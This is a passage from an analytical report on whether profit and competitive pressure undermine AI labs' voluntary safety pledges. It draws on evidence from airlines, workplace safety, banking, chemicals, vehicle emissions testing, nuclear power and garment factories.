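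Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Even 20 evaluators at $1 million a year each would cost only about 0.03 percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. The greater risk is that evaluators might discover a broken promise or leak a trade secret. They could make other pledges more credible by making violations more likely to be detected, but they could not stop a model themselves. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that at most labs an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot halt anything.

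Rivals responded quickly. Altman agreed with the proposal and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In its policy plan, OpenAI promised to develop voluntary standards with other labs, with or without government support, and to press for international methods for deciding when to slow or stop development.

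Agreeing to a coordinated slowdown requires no sacrifice until somebody has to slow down. Amodei wrote that it would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible aim for a common rule, but supporting the proposal does not show what a lab would sacrifice by itself. The prospectus that Anthropic published six weeks later did not go much further. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that the company will admit the evaluators but wants everything else to apply to the whole industry. The essay and the prospectus are consistent, then, and the only new promise in either required little sacrifice. Anthropic did act alone on a small scale in November, with its 14-day wait and the postponed model.

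Some critics think investors would prevent a slowdown even if the labs wanted one. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed up to $517 billion of computing agreements in the eleven months to August 2026, and they argue that this money is a bet on speed. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, predicted that labs would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient, because investors and computing suppliers would not accept lower returns.

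This argument is plausible but incomplete. Labs would still have to pay for computing during any slowdown, but if a rule slowed all of them, customers would have no better model to switch to, so most of the revenue would continue. A lab that slowed down alone would have the same bills and fewer customers. Large computing contracts therefore make rivalry more dangerous, but they do less to explain why labs would resist a limit that applied to all of them. Investors have not always punished caution either. Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it had postponed a model.

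### Do richer companies score better?

Company ratings cover more firms than these cases do. The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories for its July 2026 index. The reviewers relied mainly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, along with a survey of the companies. The table shows the results for eight of the nine, as reported by Axios, beside a rough description of each company's finances.

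| Company | Result | Answered the survey? | Finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, first place | Yes | Close to break-even, with a lot of cash |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Costs more than twice its revenue |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Parent very profitable from advertising |
| Meta | Fourth place | Yes | Very profitable from advertising |
| Alibaba | Above a failing grade | No | Large online shopping business |
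| xAI | Failed, seventh place | No | Part of SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | Failed | No | Very low prices, open-weight models |
| Mistral | Failed | No | Backed by investors, open-weight models |

A company's wealth does not predict its ranking well. OpenAI received the same grade as Google DeepMind and finished ahead of Meta, though Google DeepMind and Meta both have enormous profits to draw on. The pattern is similar in the White House scores compiled by Wang and colleagues, where OpenAI and Anthropic ranked highest and Apple scored 13 percent, far below the average of 53 percent.

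The bottom of the table gives the profit explanation more support. DeepSeek and Mistral, which both publish open-weight models, failed. Alibaba also publishes them but has a large business to pay for them, and it passed. But xAI failed too, even though SpaceX backs it and it sells mostly closed models.

Disclosure could explain much of this. All three companies that failed were among the four that did not answer the survey. If answering had nothing to do with grades, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time. The reviewers may have marked companies down for missing information, or companies with little safety work may have had little to report. These explanations imply different things about whether a company keeps its promises, and we can't tell from the grades which is right. The White House scores have the same weakness.

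Mistral objects that the index penalizes open-weight developers. It told Axios that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a safeguard. This argument is reasonable for some controls on how people use a model, but it is a weaker excuse for not publishing a safety framework. Mistral promised a framework in Seoul and, according to METR, still lacked one in late 2025.

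Size, country and culture also matter. A large company can employ people to write policies and answer surveys. A Chinese lab works under different laws and may publish less for foreign readers. Anthropic and OpenAI attract employees who care a lot about AI risk, and journalists watch them more closely than Apple's AI team. The institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk, and its reviewers share many of its concerns, so their standards may suit some companies better than others.

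These differences could hide a real benefit of profit. Suppose every company starts with 40 points, a strong focus on AI safety adds 40, and high profits add 10. A loss-making lab with that focus would score 80, and a highly profitable company without it would score 50. High profits would then appear to lower the score by 30 points, even though they raise it by 10. These effects would be very hard to separate with only nine companies in one study and sixteen in the other.

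Neither rating is a good test of whether companies keep expensive promises, because a company that never pledged to pause has no pledge to weaken. The reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on their earlier pause commitments, and those four companies took the top four places in the index.

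## Profit and safety in airlines, workplaces and banks

Companies under financial strain tend to have somewhat worse safety records. In studies of airlines and workplaces, a large change in a company's finances typically goes with a 5 to 15 percent change in its accident or injury rate. But injuries can also rise when business is booming, and economists disagree about whether competition makes banks riskier.

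Researchers can study these industries by comparing years of company accounts with official records of accidents, injuries and bank failures. But the companies have to meet legal standards, so the studies show how finances affect the effort a company puts into safety, and only indirectly whether it would keep a promise that no law required.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident records of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year. A same-year comparison could mislead, because an accident costs money and so lowers that year's margin. Rose adjusted for the number and length of flights, each airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected every airline.

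When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, its accident rate was about 7.4 percent lower. At the average rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights. The estimate is fairly imprecise, but the link became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average. This makes it unlikely that the whole result is due to good managers, who might both earn profits and prevent accidents.

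The next table shows the estimated effect of a one-point increase in operating margin for airlines of different sizes, across several versions of the analysis. An incident is a dangerous event, such as a near collision, that does not cause serious injury or damage.

| Size of airline | Change in accident rate | Change in reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −2.0% to −2.8% | −4% to −8% |
| Medium | −0.4% to −1.8% | −1.9% to −2.7% |
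| Large | +0.2% to −0.7% | +0.7% to +1.4% |

Profit seems to matter most for the smaller airlines, although even these were fairly large companies, since Rose left out commuter carriers. Accidents are so rare that chance could explain the differences in the first column. The differences in reported incidents are too large to be due to chance, but airlines have some choice about what to report. A careful airline may report more of its incidents, so the figures for large airlines don't necessarily mean that profit made them less safe.

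Rose suggests that federal inspectors may watch large airlines more closely, or that large airlines may find it easier to raise money. Frontier labs resemble large airlines in their access to money, but they have no comparable inspectors. If inspection protects safety at large airlines in a bad year, the labs lack that protection.

The study also can't distinguish the effect of an airline's ability to pay for safety from the effect of its willingness to do so. An unprofitable airline may be unable to pay for maintenance and training, or its owners may have less future business to protect and so less reason to spend on safety. Either would lead to more accidents.

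Other airline studies give a less consistent picture. Several earlier ones found little connection between finances and accidents, which Rose attributes to their small samples. Evans (1989) studied 105 carriers and reached almost the same estimate as Rose, but a less precise one. According to a summary by Brigham Young University, Madsen's later study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 found instead that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. It also found that an accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal.

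If Madsen is right, the risk is highest at airlines close enough to a profit target that a small saving could decide whether they reach it, rather than at those losing the most money. That supports the idea that pressure to meet targets makes airlines less safe more than the idea that poor airlines can't afford safety.

Airlines also provide some evidence about competition itself. Until the late 1970s, a federal board restrained price competition between US airlines. Accident risk did not rise in Rose's 1990 data after Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, despite the concern, described in Rose's research survey *Fear of Flying?*, that the industry's good safety record had depended on this economic regulation. Fiercer price competition did not cause an obvious decline in safety while the Federal Aviation Administration continued to enforce a common set of safety rules, though better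 technology could have hidden a modest harmful effect.

### Debt, cash flow and workplace injuries

Workplace injuries are much more common than plane crashes, so researchers can detect smaller effects. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched US government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies, excluding banks and regulated utilities. Their main sample has 43,721 yearly records from factories, shops, offices and other workplaces.

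They first found that when a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, its injury rate was 5.6 percent higher the following year, and its rate of injuries serious enough to cause a day off work was 6.5 percent higher. The 5.6 percent difference is larger than existing estimates of the effect of either a safety inspection that leads to a fine or a new trade union. Future debt did not predict current injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt.

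The evidence on cash was weaker. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this relationship disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Other features of cash-rich companies, such as better management, may explain the original difference.

To get closer to cause and effect, Cohn and Wardlaw examined three events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The table shows what their results imply for a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15 percent of a company's assets.

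| Event | Companies affected | Implied effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with profits abroad | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Less certain when comparing workplaces in the same industry |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Those with a lot of debt coming due | 11.9% more with less cash | Affected and unaffected companies already differed |
| Oil price swings, 2002–2009 | Oil producers that also owned other businesses | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 19 oil producers |

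The oil test relies on the fact that when oil prices rise, an oil company has more money to spend at its chemical plant, even if nothing about the plant has changed. Each of the three tests has a different serious weakness, but their results are all in the same direction. The effects of the tax cut and the oil price were also stronger in companies with more debt.

This is good evidence for the ability channel. Safety spending is easy to postpone because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard for managers to measure. Cohn and Wardlaw give the example of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was one of the largest oil companies in the world, so a site can have a tight budget even if its parent company isn't poor.

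Companies also have financial reasons to prevent workplace injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate very roughly that each injury costs the employer $99,000, including lost work and the higher wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. A company that wants to avoid those costs will probably spend more on safety when it can afford to. Extra cash would do less to prevent an AI disaster that mostly harmed outsiders, because the lab would have less reason to spend it on prevention.

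However, Filer and Golbe (2003), whose work Cohn and Wardlaw discuss, found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Their sample was small, and they counted violations found by inspectors rather than injuries. A company can make work more dangerous by cutting training or overloading its workers without breaking a specific rule.

### When business is too good

Higher profit gives a company more money for safety, but it can also make every hour of work more valuable. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated these effects at US metal mines. When the world price of a mine's metal rose, for reasons the mine couldn't control, injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially. But when a mine received more cash without any increase in the value of its output, injuries fell.

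Having more money therefore made mines safer, as the ability channel predicts, but the temptation to produce more outweighed this effect. A mine loses more revenue by stopping a machine for repairs when metal is expensive, just as a lab loses more by postponing a model when customers will pay a lot for it.

The mines are especially useful for separating the effects of profit from those of rivalry, because a mine sells at the world price and doesn't lose customers to faster competitors. Their managers still cut corners on safety when output became more valuable, so high profits can evidently weaken restraint even without competitive pressure.

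If labs behaved like mines, the falling prices of 2026 would have made them more careful on balance. That prediction is shaky, because lower prices may also push labs to release new models faster to win back revenue. But it shows that the source of a company's profit matters, since revenue from a model already on sale can pay for safety work, while revenue expected from the next model is a reason to hurry.

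### Profit forecasts and lenders

Stock market analysts forecast what listed companies will earn, and a company's shares may fall if it earns less. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) asked whether managers cut back on safety to meet these forecasts. Their sample covers 868 companies and 35,350 yearly workplace records, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). The sample excludes financial companies and those in regulated industries.

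OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports that, in data for 2002 to 2011, about one worker in 24 was injured or became ill at companies that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel found that injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher at companies that met or just beat forecasts.

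Companies that had narrowly met their forecasts had the worst injury records, as in Madsen's airline study. Companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries, which suggests that low profit was not the problem. Caskey and Ozel found that the companies that narrowly met their forecasts had also increased workloads and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending, the kind that managers can reduce at short notice.

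The main weakness is that companies aren't randomly assigned to narrowly beat profit forecasts. An unexpected rush of orders at the end of a quarter could cause injuries among tired workers and lift profits just above the forecast, even if nobody was thinking about investors. Such a rush would also explain the heavier workloads, though it explains the spending cuts less well.

Lenders can exert similar pressure. Loan agreements often include financial conditions, such as a limit on total debt, and breaching one gives the lender more say in how the company operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces became more dangerous after such breaches, which it attributes to lenders' demands for lower costs. But a struggling company may also cut costs without being pushed, so it is hard to separate the lender's influence from the effects of the trouble that caused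 the breach.

Attention from investors can also improve safety. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts. These companies spent more on safety and were more likely to link their chief executive's pay to it. The two findings are compatible because analysts may notice a poor safety record over several years but miss a small cut made in the last weeks of a quarter.

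### Why a profitable bank might take fewer risks

Banks provide the most direct test of the willingness channel. A bank's charter value is what its expected future profits are worth today, and its owners lose that value if the bank fails. But deposit insurance repays the bank's customers, so the owners keep the gains from a risky loan while leaving much of the loss to the insurer.

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, model how competition changes this choice. A bank stays prudent if:

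extra profit from gambling now ≤ chance that the gamble fails × charter value

This resembles the reputation condition, but here a regulator closes the failed bank, so the penalty does not depend on customers noticing or caring.

The following figures are invented. A bank holds $100 of deposits and none of its owners' money. Prudent loans return 8 percent a year. Risky loans return 12 percent four times out of five but lose 30 percent the rest of the time, so they return much less on average. The owners value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. The table compares a bank that pays its depositors 5 percent with one that has to pay 7 percent to keep them.

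| | Pays depositors 5% | Pays depositors 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from prudent loans | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Average profit from gambling | $5.60 | $4.00 |
| Extra profit from gambling now | $2.60 | $3.00 |
| Charter value | $27.00 | $9.00 |
| Average loss of charter value | $5.40 | $1.80 |
| Best choice for the owners | Prudent loans | Gamble |

Competition for depositors cuts the charter value by two-thirds. It also makes gambling slightly more attractive, because the owners of a failed bank don't have to pay the higher interest. In this example, the bank switches to gambling once it has to pay depositors more than 6.4 percent.

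Regulators can discourage banks from gambling by requiring owners to invest more of their own money, which they lose if the bank fails. But Hellmann and colleagues point out that this capital is expensive, so the requirement also reduces future profits and gives owners less to protect. They propose also limiting the interest that banks may pay depositors, which would protect profits in order to make banks safer. This proposal is the closest this research comes to treating thin margins as the problem.

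### The evidence from American banks

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested this idea on US banks. Deposit insurance had always rewarded risk-taking, yet it worked well for most of fifty years before serious problems appeared in the early 1980s. To explain the timing, Keeley proposed that growing competition had eroded charter values, and that banks responded by making riskier investments and holding less capital.

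Keeley estimated the charter value of large banks by comparing their market value with the recorded value of their assets. A bank that investors valued well above that figure presumably had profitable years ahead. Banks with lower charter values took more risk, as the theory predicts.

The measure could exaggerate this link. If investors suspect that a bank has bad loans whose losses it hasn't yet recorded, they will pay less for its shares. The bank will then appear to have a low charter value as well as a high risk of failure, whether or not competition contributed to either. The timing also doesn't fit the link perfectly. According to *Sources of Bank Charter Values*, Keeley's measure fell sharply in the 1970s but had partly recovered by the mid-1980s, when many banks were failing.

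In *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators*, Park and Peristiani estimated each bank company's chance of failure between 1986 and 1992, and tried to adjust for hidden losses. More risk made shareholders better off only when that chance exceeded about 17 percent a year, and only about 3 percent of the companies were above that level. Even in a banking crisis, most owners had too much to lose by taking more risk. A modest fall in profit may therefore change little until a company is already close to failure.

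Tighter regulation may also make charter value less important. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that charter value restrained banks' risk-taking less in later years, even though average charter values had risen. They link the change to larger capital reserves and stricter supervision.

### Can competition make banks safer?

Boyd and de Nicoló's *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) called the evidence that competition makes banks riskier "mixed". It also argued that the usual theory overlooks borrowers. Banks that compete for depositors usually compete for borrowers too, which lowers the interest on loans and can lead borrowers to take fewer risks.

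Suppose a business can turn a $100 loan into $120 for certain, or into $130 with a 60 percent chance and nothing otherwise. If the loan costs 12 percent, the safe project leaves the owner $8 and the risky one $10.80 on average, because a bankrupt owner doesn't repay the loan. At 4 percent, the safe project leaves $16 and the risky one $15.60, so the owner chooses the safe project. The bank then earns less interest but is more likely to get its money back. Boyd, Jalal and De Nicolò later tested this theory and found no evidence that countries have to choose between competition and stable banks.

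*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010) points out that lower interest rates also reduce what a bank earns from borrowers who repay, leaving it less money to absorb losses from those who don't. In the model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, thinner margins make banks more cautious, because they fear failure, but still more likely to fail. A higher failure rate therefore doesn't prove that owners became reckless.

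The statistical studies don't settle the dispute. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová, 2015) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection between competition and stability on average. The results depended partly on how researchers defined the two terms. An average near zero could also hide harmful effects in some markets and helpful ones in others.

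The borrower argument has no close equivalent in AI. Cheap tokens don't obviously make a lab's customers more careful, and may let more people misuse a model. The narrower claim that owners take fewer risks when they have valuable future profits to lose is the part of the banking research that applies best to labs.

### AI labs with low operating profits and a lot of cash

Airlines and banks are a poor guide to a company that reports an operating loss while investors value it at more than a trillion dollars. For example, Rose's formula would predict almost five times as many accidents at OpenAI's 2025 operating margin of minus 160 percent as at break-even. The data provide no basis for that prediction, because an airline with such losses would soon stop flying.

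Anthropic has far too much cash to resemble the strained companies in the workplace studies. Its computing contracts are a better reason for concern because, even though they aren't all debt, they oblige the company to make large payments before it can spend money on anything else. OpenAI, which spends more than twice its revenue, is closer to the companies for which Cohn and Wardlaw found that extra cash mattered most.

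Charter value and operating profit lead to different conclusions. Anthropic's stock market value after its first day of trading was more than thirteen times the cash it held in September, so most of that value reflected the future profits investors expected. By Keeley's reasoning, its owners should be very reluctant to risk a disaster that could close the company. The same could be true of OpenAI, despite its losses, as long as its investors expect it to become very profitable.

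But a bank protects its charter value by being careful, while a lab that waits can lose future profits to a rival. As with the premium in reputation theory, larger future profits give a lab more to lose from waiting as well as from a disaster. Charter value is therefore a reason for a lab to spend on security or on tests that don't slow it down, but a much weaker reason to pause unilaterally.

A company can respond to a bad year by cutting its safety training a little, and its injury rate may then rise by a few percent. But a pledge to withhold a dangerous model is usually all or nothing, so a small increase in financial strain might have no effect on it, or might be just enough to make the lab abandon it.

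Legal minimums probably reduce these effects. An airline in financial trouble can postpone some maintenance, but it can't legally stop inspecting its planes. Voluntary pledges have no such minimum, so the same strain could affect them more.

Pressure to meet analysts' quarterly forecasts is likely to matter more now that Anthropic is a listed company, which it wasn't when it withdrew its pause pledge. The studies by Madsen and by Caskey and Ozel suggest that the temptation to compromise on safety may be greatest when releasing a model two weeks earlier would be just enough to meet the forecast, rather than in a terrible quarter.

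## Self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power, garments and vehicle testing

In other industries, the success of self-regulation has depended more on who checked compliance and the consequences of a breach than on how much the companies earned. Garages in New York passed polluting cars to protect their repair business, which had a profit margin of about 50 percent. American nuclear plants showed no clear decline in safety after losing their guaranteed income. Thin margins mattered most in garment factories, which often struggled to pay for repairs.

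These cases resemble AI pledges more than the airline and workplace studies do, because the companies wrote the rules themselves or had to enforce them against their own customers. If low profits were the main threat to such schemes, the schemes should fail mostly in low-profit industries.

### Chemicals: a code without outside checks

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1989 the main US trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made its members adopt Responsible Care, a program that had begun in Canada. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and in the first decade the association expelled no company for falling short.

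King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the program using the toxic emissions figures that US factories must report by law. The data cover 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

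Members polluted more than similar companies when the program began, and they did not clean up faster afterward. From 1990 on, companies outside the program increased their average yearly cut in emissions by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by only about 2. The evidence that members did worse is not very strong, because the difference in relative emissions was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully. But none of the tests showed that the program helped its members improve faster.

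King and Lenox did not measure profits, so they can't rule out that some members were short of money. Low margins are still an unlikely explanation, because members and non-members sold similar products and members tended to be larger and better known. A more likely explanation is that joining improved a company's image whether or not the company cut its emissions, because outsiders couldn't easily tell careful members from careless ones.

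The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked to other industries for lessons after the 2010 spill, took a more favorable view of Responsible Care. It cited research finding that executives from leading companies pressured those that ignored the codes, but any such pressure was too weak to show up in the emissions data.

By 2002 the industry had replaced its original codes and added a compulsory security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The research played a direct role in reforming the program, according to King's account in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. But the emissions study ends in 1996, so it can't show whether outside verification worked.

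Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half during the study period. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had improved mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. A company's improvement is therefore weak evidence that its pledge caused it, unless similar companies without the pledge did worse.

### Vehicle testing: competing to be lenient

New York licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. The state relies on them to enforce a rule that their customers would often prefer them to ignore, though honest testing is a legal requirement rather than a voluntary pledge. The state also fixes the fee, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied. Garages therefore can't compete on the price of a test, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail.

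*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle tests from 2007 to 2010. About 93 percent of cars passed. Each additional testing station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Because so few cars failed, this means each extra rival led stations to pass roughly one in 100 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

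Two comparisons suggest that the cause was cheating. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbors. Each additional rival also raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on that of cars built from 2001 onward, whose tests were harder to rig. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but the car's computer then needs time to repeat its checks, and the rules let older cars take the test with two checks unfinished and newer cars with only one. This small change in the test seems to have removed most of the harm from competition.

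These garages cheated even though their work was profitable. Failing a car made its owner 11 percent less likely to return the next year, and garages typically kept about half of what they charged for repairs as gross profit. On a car that needed $2,200 of service a year, that would be $1,100, at least 40 times the test fee. Reputation theory assumes that customers leave businesses that cheat, but these customers were more likely to leave a garage that honestly failed their car. Higher profit margins therefore made cheating more tempting, as they might for an AI lab whose customers want a new model sooner than its pledge allows.

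New stations provide the best evidence on financial weakness, since about 40 percent of them closed within a year. With no rivals nearby, their pass rate was about one percentage point lower than that of established stations. But it rose at least three times as much with each additional rival, and the estimates imply that new stations were more lenient than established ones once they had five or more rivals. So a weak position did not lead to cheating by itself, but it seems to have made rivalry more harmful. Bennett and colleagues did not have the stations' accounts, so inexperience or a lack of regular customers could also explain the difference.

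The state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licenses, about 1.5 percent of the total, but this evidently did not stop the cheating. Stricter limits may not help either if garages can still manipulate the results. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

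### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that owned nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They feared that another accident anywhere could close the whole industry. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote one chief executive as saying "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee".

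The Deepwater Horizon commission described how INPO's inspection system worked in 2010. About 20 inspectors, some of them on loan from other power companies, spent two weeks at each site every two years. INPO then graded the sites from 1 to 5 and revealed the grades to all the chief executives in a private room. Executives whose sites had poor grades had to explain themselves to the others. Sites with better grades also paid less for insurance, and the industry's insurer would probably have dropped a company that left INPO.

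The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could not close a plant, but it could report problems to the federal safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had that power. INPO also had influence over managers. From 1984 its inspectors repeatedly found serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The company resisted for years, until an industry panel criticized its leaders and the company's board pushed them into early retirement.

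Secrecy seems to have made INPO's inspectors more candid. INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers, but inspectors softened their criticism because the executives who oversaw INPO worried about how others might use the reports. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner. Such secrecy is safer when a regulator also inspects the plants, as the NRC did.

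The inspections were cheap compared with the cost of a shutdown. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor. According to Taylor and Wolak, a plant in a competitive market spent about $15 to produce a megawatt-hour of electricity and sold it for $50 to $60. A reactor producing 1,000 megawatts would lose at least $840,000 each day it was closed, almost as much as its share of INPO's annual budget.

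This success might have depended on protected profits. When the industry founded INPO, state regulators set electricity prices that covered a power company's approved costs, including safety costs. King and Lenox mention the lack of competition as one reason INPO may have worked better than Responsible Care.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested what happened when that protection ended. Around 2000, power companies sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers, which had to accept the market price for electricity. Hausman compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at reactors whose prices states still regulated. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed safety equally in both groups.

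Safety at the reactors that changed hands did not get worse and may have improved. They had fewer emergency shutdowns, fires and serious penalties from the regulator, and their workers received less radiation, even though the reactors produced more electricity. Hausman suggests that the owners became more careful because they now lost a lot of profit whenever a safety problem closed a plant. Under the old rules, a company could often pass its costs on to customers.

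The improvement is uncertain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was not significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. They disagree about whether safety improved, but neither side found that it declined. Even so, a lack of small incidents can't prove that the risk of a rare disaster stayed the same.

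The independent producers earned large operating profits in those years, so Hausman's result fits the claim that a high premium makes a company careful. The later fall in electricity prices was a harder test. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Challenges of Operating Nuclear Power Plants in the United States* estimated that 19 of the 33 plants in competitive markets might not cover their fuel and running costs in 2016. Hausman had warned that an owner might skip repairs at a plant about to close.

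Many of the weakest plants did close. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power* (2025) counted 13 reactor closures since 2013. Eight were in competitive markets, about a fifth of the reactors there, compared with about 7 percent where states regulated prices. But 91 of the 94 remaining reactors had the top safety rating in June 2025. Even if the other three were all in competitive markets, 27 of the 30 reactors there would still have had it. These ratings are a rough measure, and state support had helped 20 reactors avoid closing. Still, there is no sign that thin margins caused a widespread decline in safety.

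Very high prices could be more dangerous. In the summer of 2011, electricity in Texas briefly cost $3,000 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn about $3 million an hour above its running costs, instead of the usual $35,000 to $45,000. Taylor and Wolak warn that an owner might then keep running a plant that should shut down for safety reasons, much as metal mines cut corners when metal prices rose.

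The experience of nuclear plants counts against the claim that low or unprotected profits undermine safety. It is less informative about rivalry, because a reactor, like a mine, can sell at the market price again as soon as it reopens. The nuclear evidence therefore does not show that a frontier lab could safely be left to regulate itself while racing others.

Cuts to federal inspections may soon make it clearer how much INPO depends on the regulator. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted for changes that, together with other cuts, reduce its routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC cites the industry's improved record. Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency* reports that such cuts allow more self-policing.

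### Garments: thin margins and a binding agreement

Clothing brands usually buy from factories they don't own. From the 1990s, many brands adopted codes of conduct for these suppliers and relied on private auditors to check compliance. The factories usually had to pay for meeting the codes, while the same brands pressed them for low prices and fast delivery.

On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Large cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside. Auditors had checked working conditions in some of the building's factories under brands' programs, but they had not checked whether the building was sound.

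Thin margins are a plausible part of the explanation. Suppose a factory has sales of $10 million a year and keeps 3 percent, or $300,000, as profit. A repair costing $250,000 would take most of that. If buyers cut the prices they pay by 2 percent, the yearly profit would fall to $100,000, and the repair would cost two and a half years' profit. Such a factory is like the subcontractor in Shleifer's argument, which can't afford the standards that a profitable brand could. But the auditors weren't looking for the danger, so more money would not have helped them find it.

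Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement that eventually covered more than 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the buildings and published the results. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford repairs, and to stop buying from factories that refused to make them. Unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke the agreement. In 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case.

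By 2019 factories had fixed about 90 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections, while prices fell. The labor researcher Mark Anner calculated that five years after the disaster, American buyers paid about 13 percent less for Bangladeshi cotton trousers, the country's main export to the United States. Anner also argues that low prices kept wages down and led to excessive overtime, problems the Accord was not designed to solve.

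The Accord made breaches easier to find and more expensive, and it made the richer companies in the supply chain partly responsible for paying. Because it changed both enforcement and funding, the improvement doesn't show that money was unimportant. The shock of the disaster would probably have led to some repairs even without the Accord.

### Where low margins mattered and where checking did

The next table compares the main schemes.

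| Scheme | Margins | Who checked | Cost of a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | Not measured | The companies themselves | Pressure from other members | Members improved no faster than others |
| New York vehicle testing | About 50% on repairs | State auditors | Loss of license, if caught | More rivals led to more lenient tests |
| US nuclear power | High in the early 2000s, very thin at many plants by 2016 | Other power companies and a regulator | Lost output, dearer insurance, managers' jobs | No clear decline in safety |
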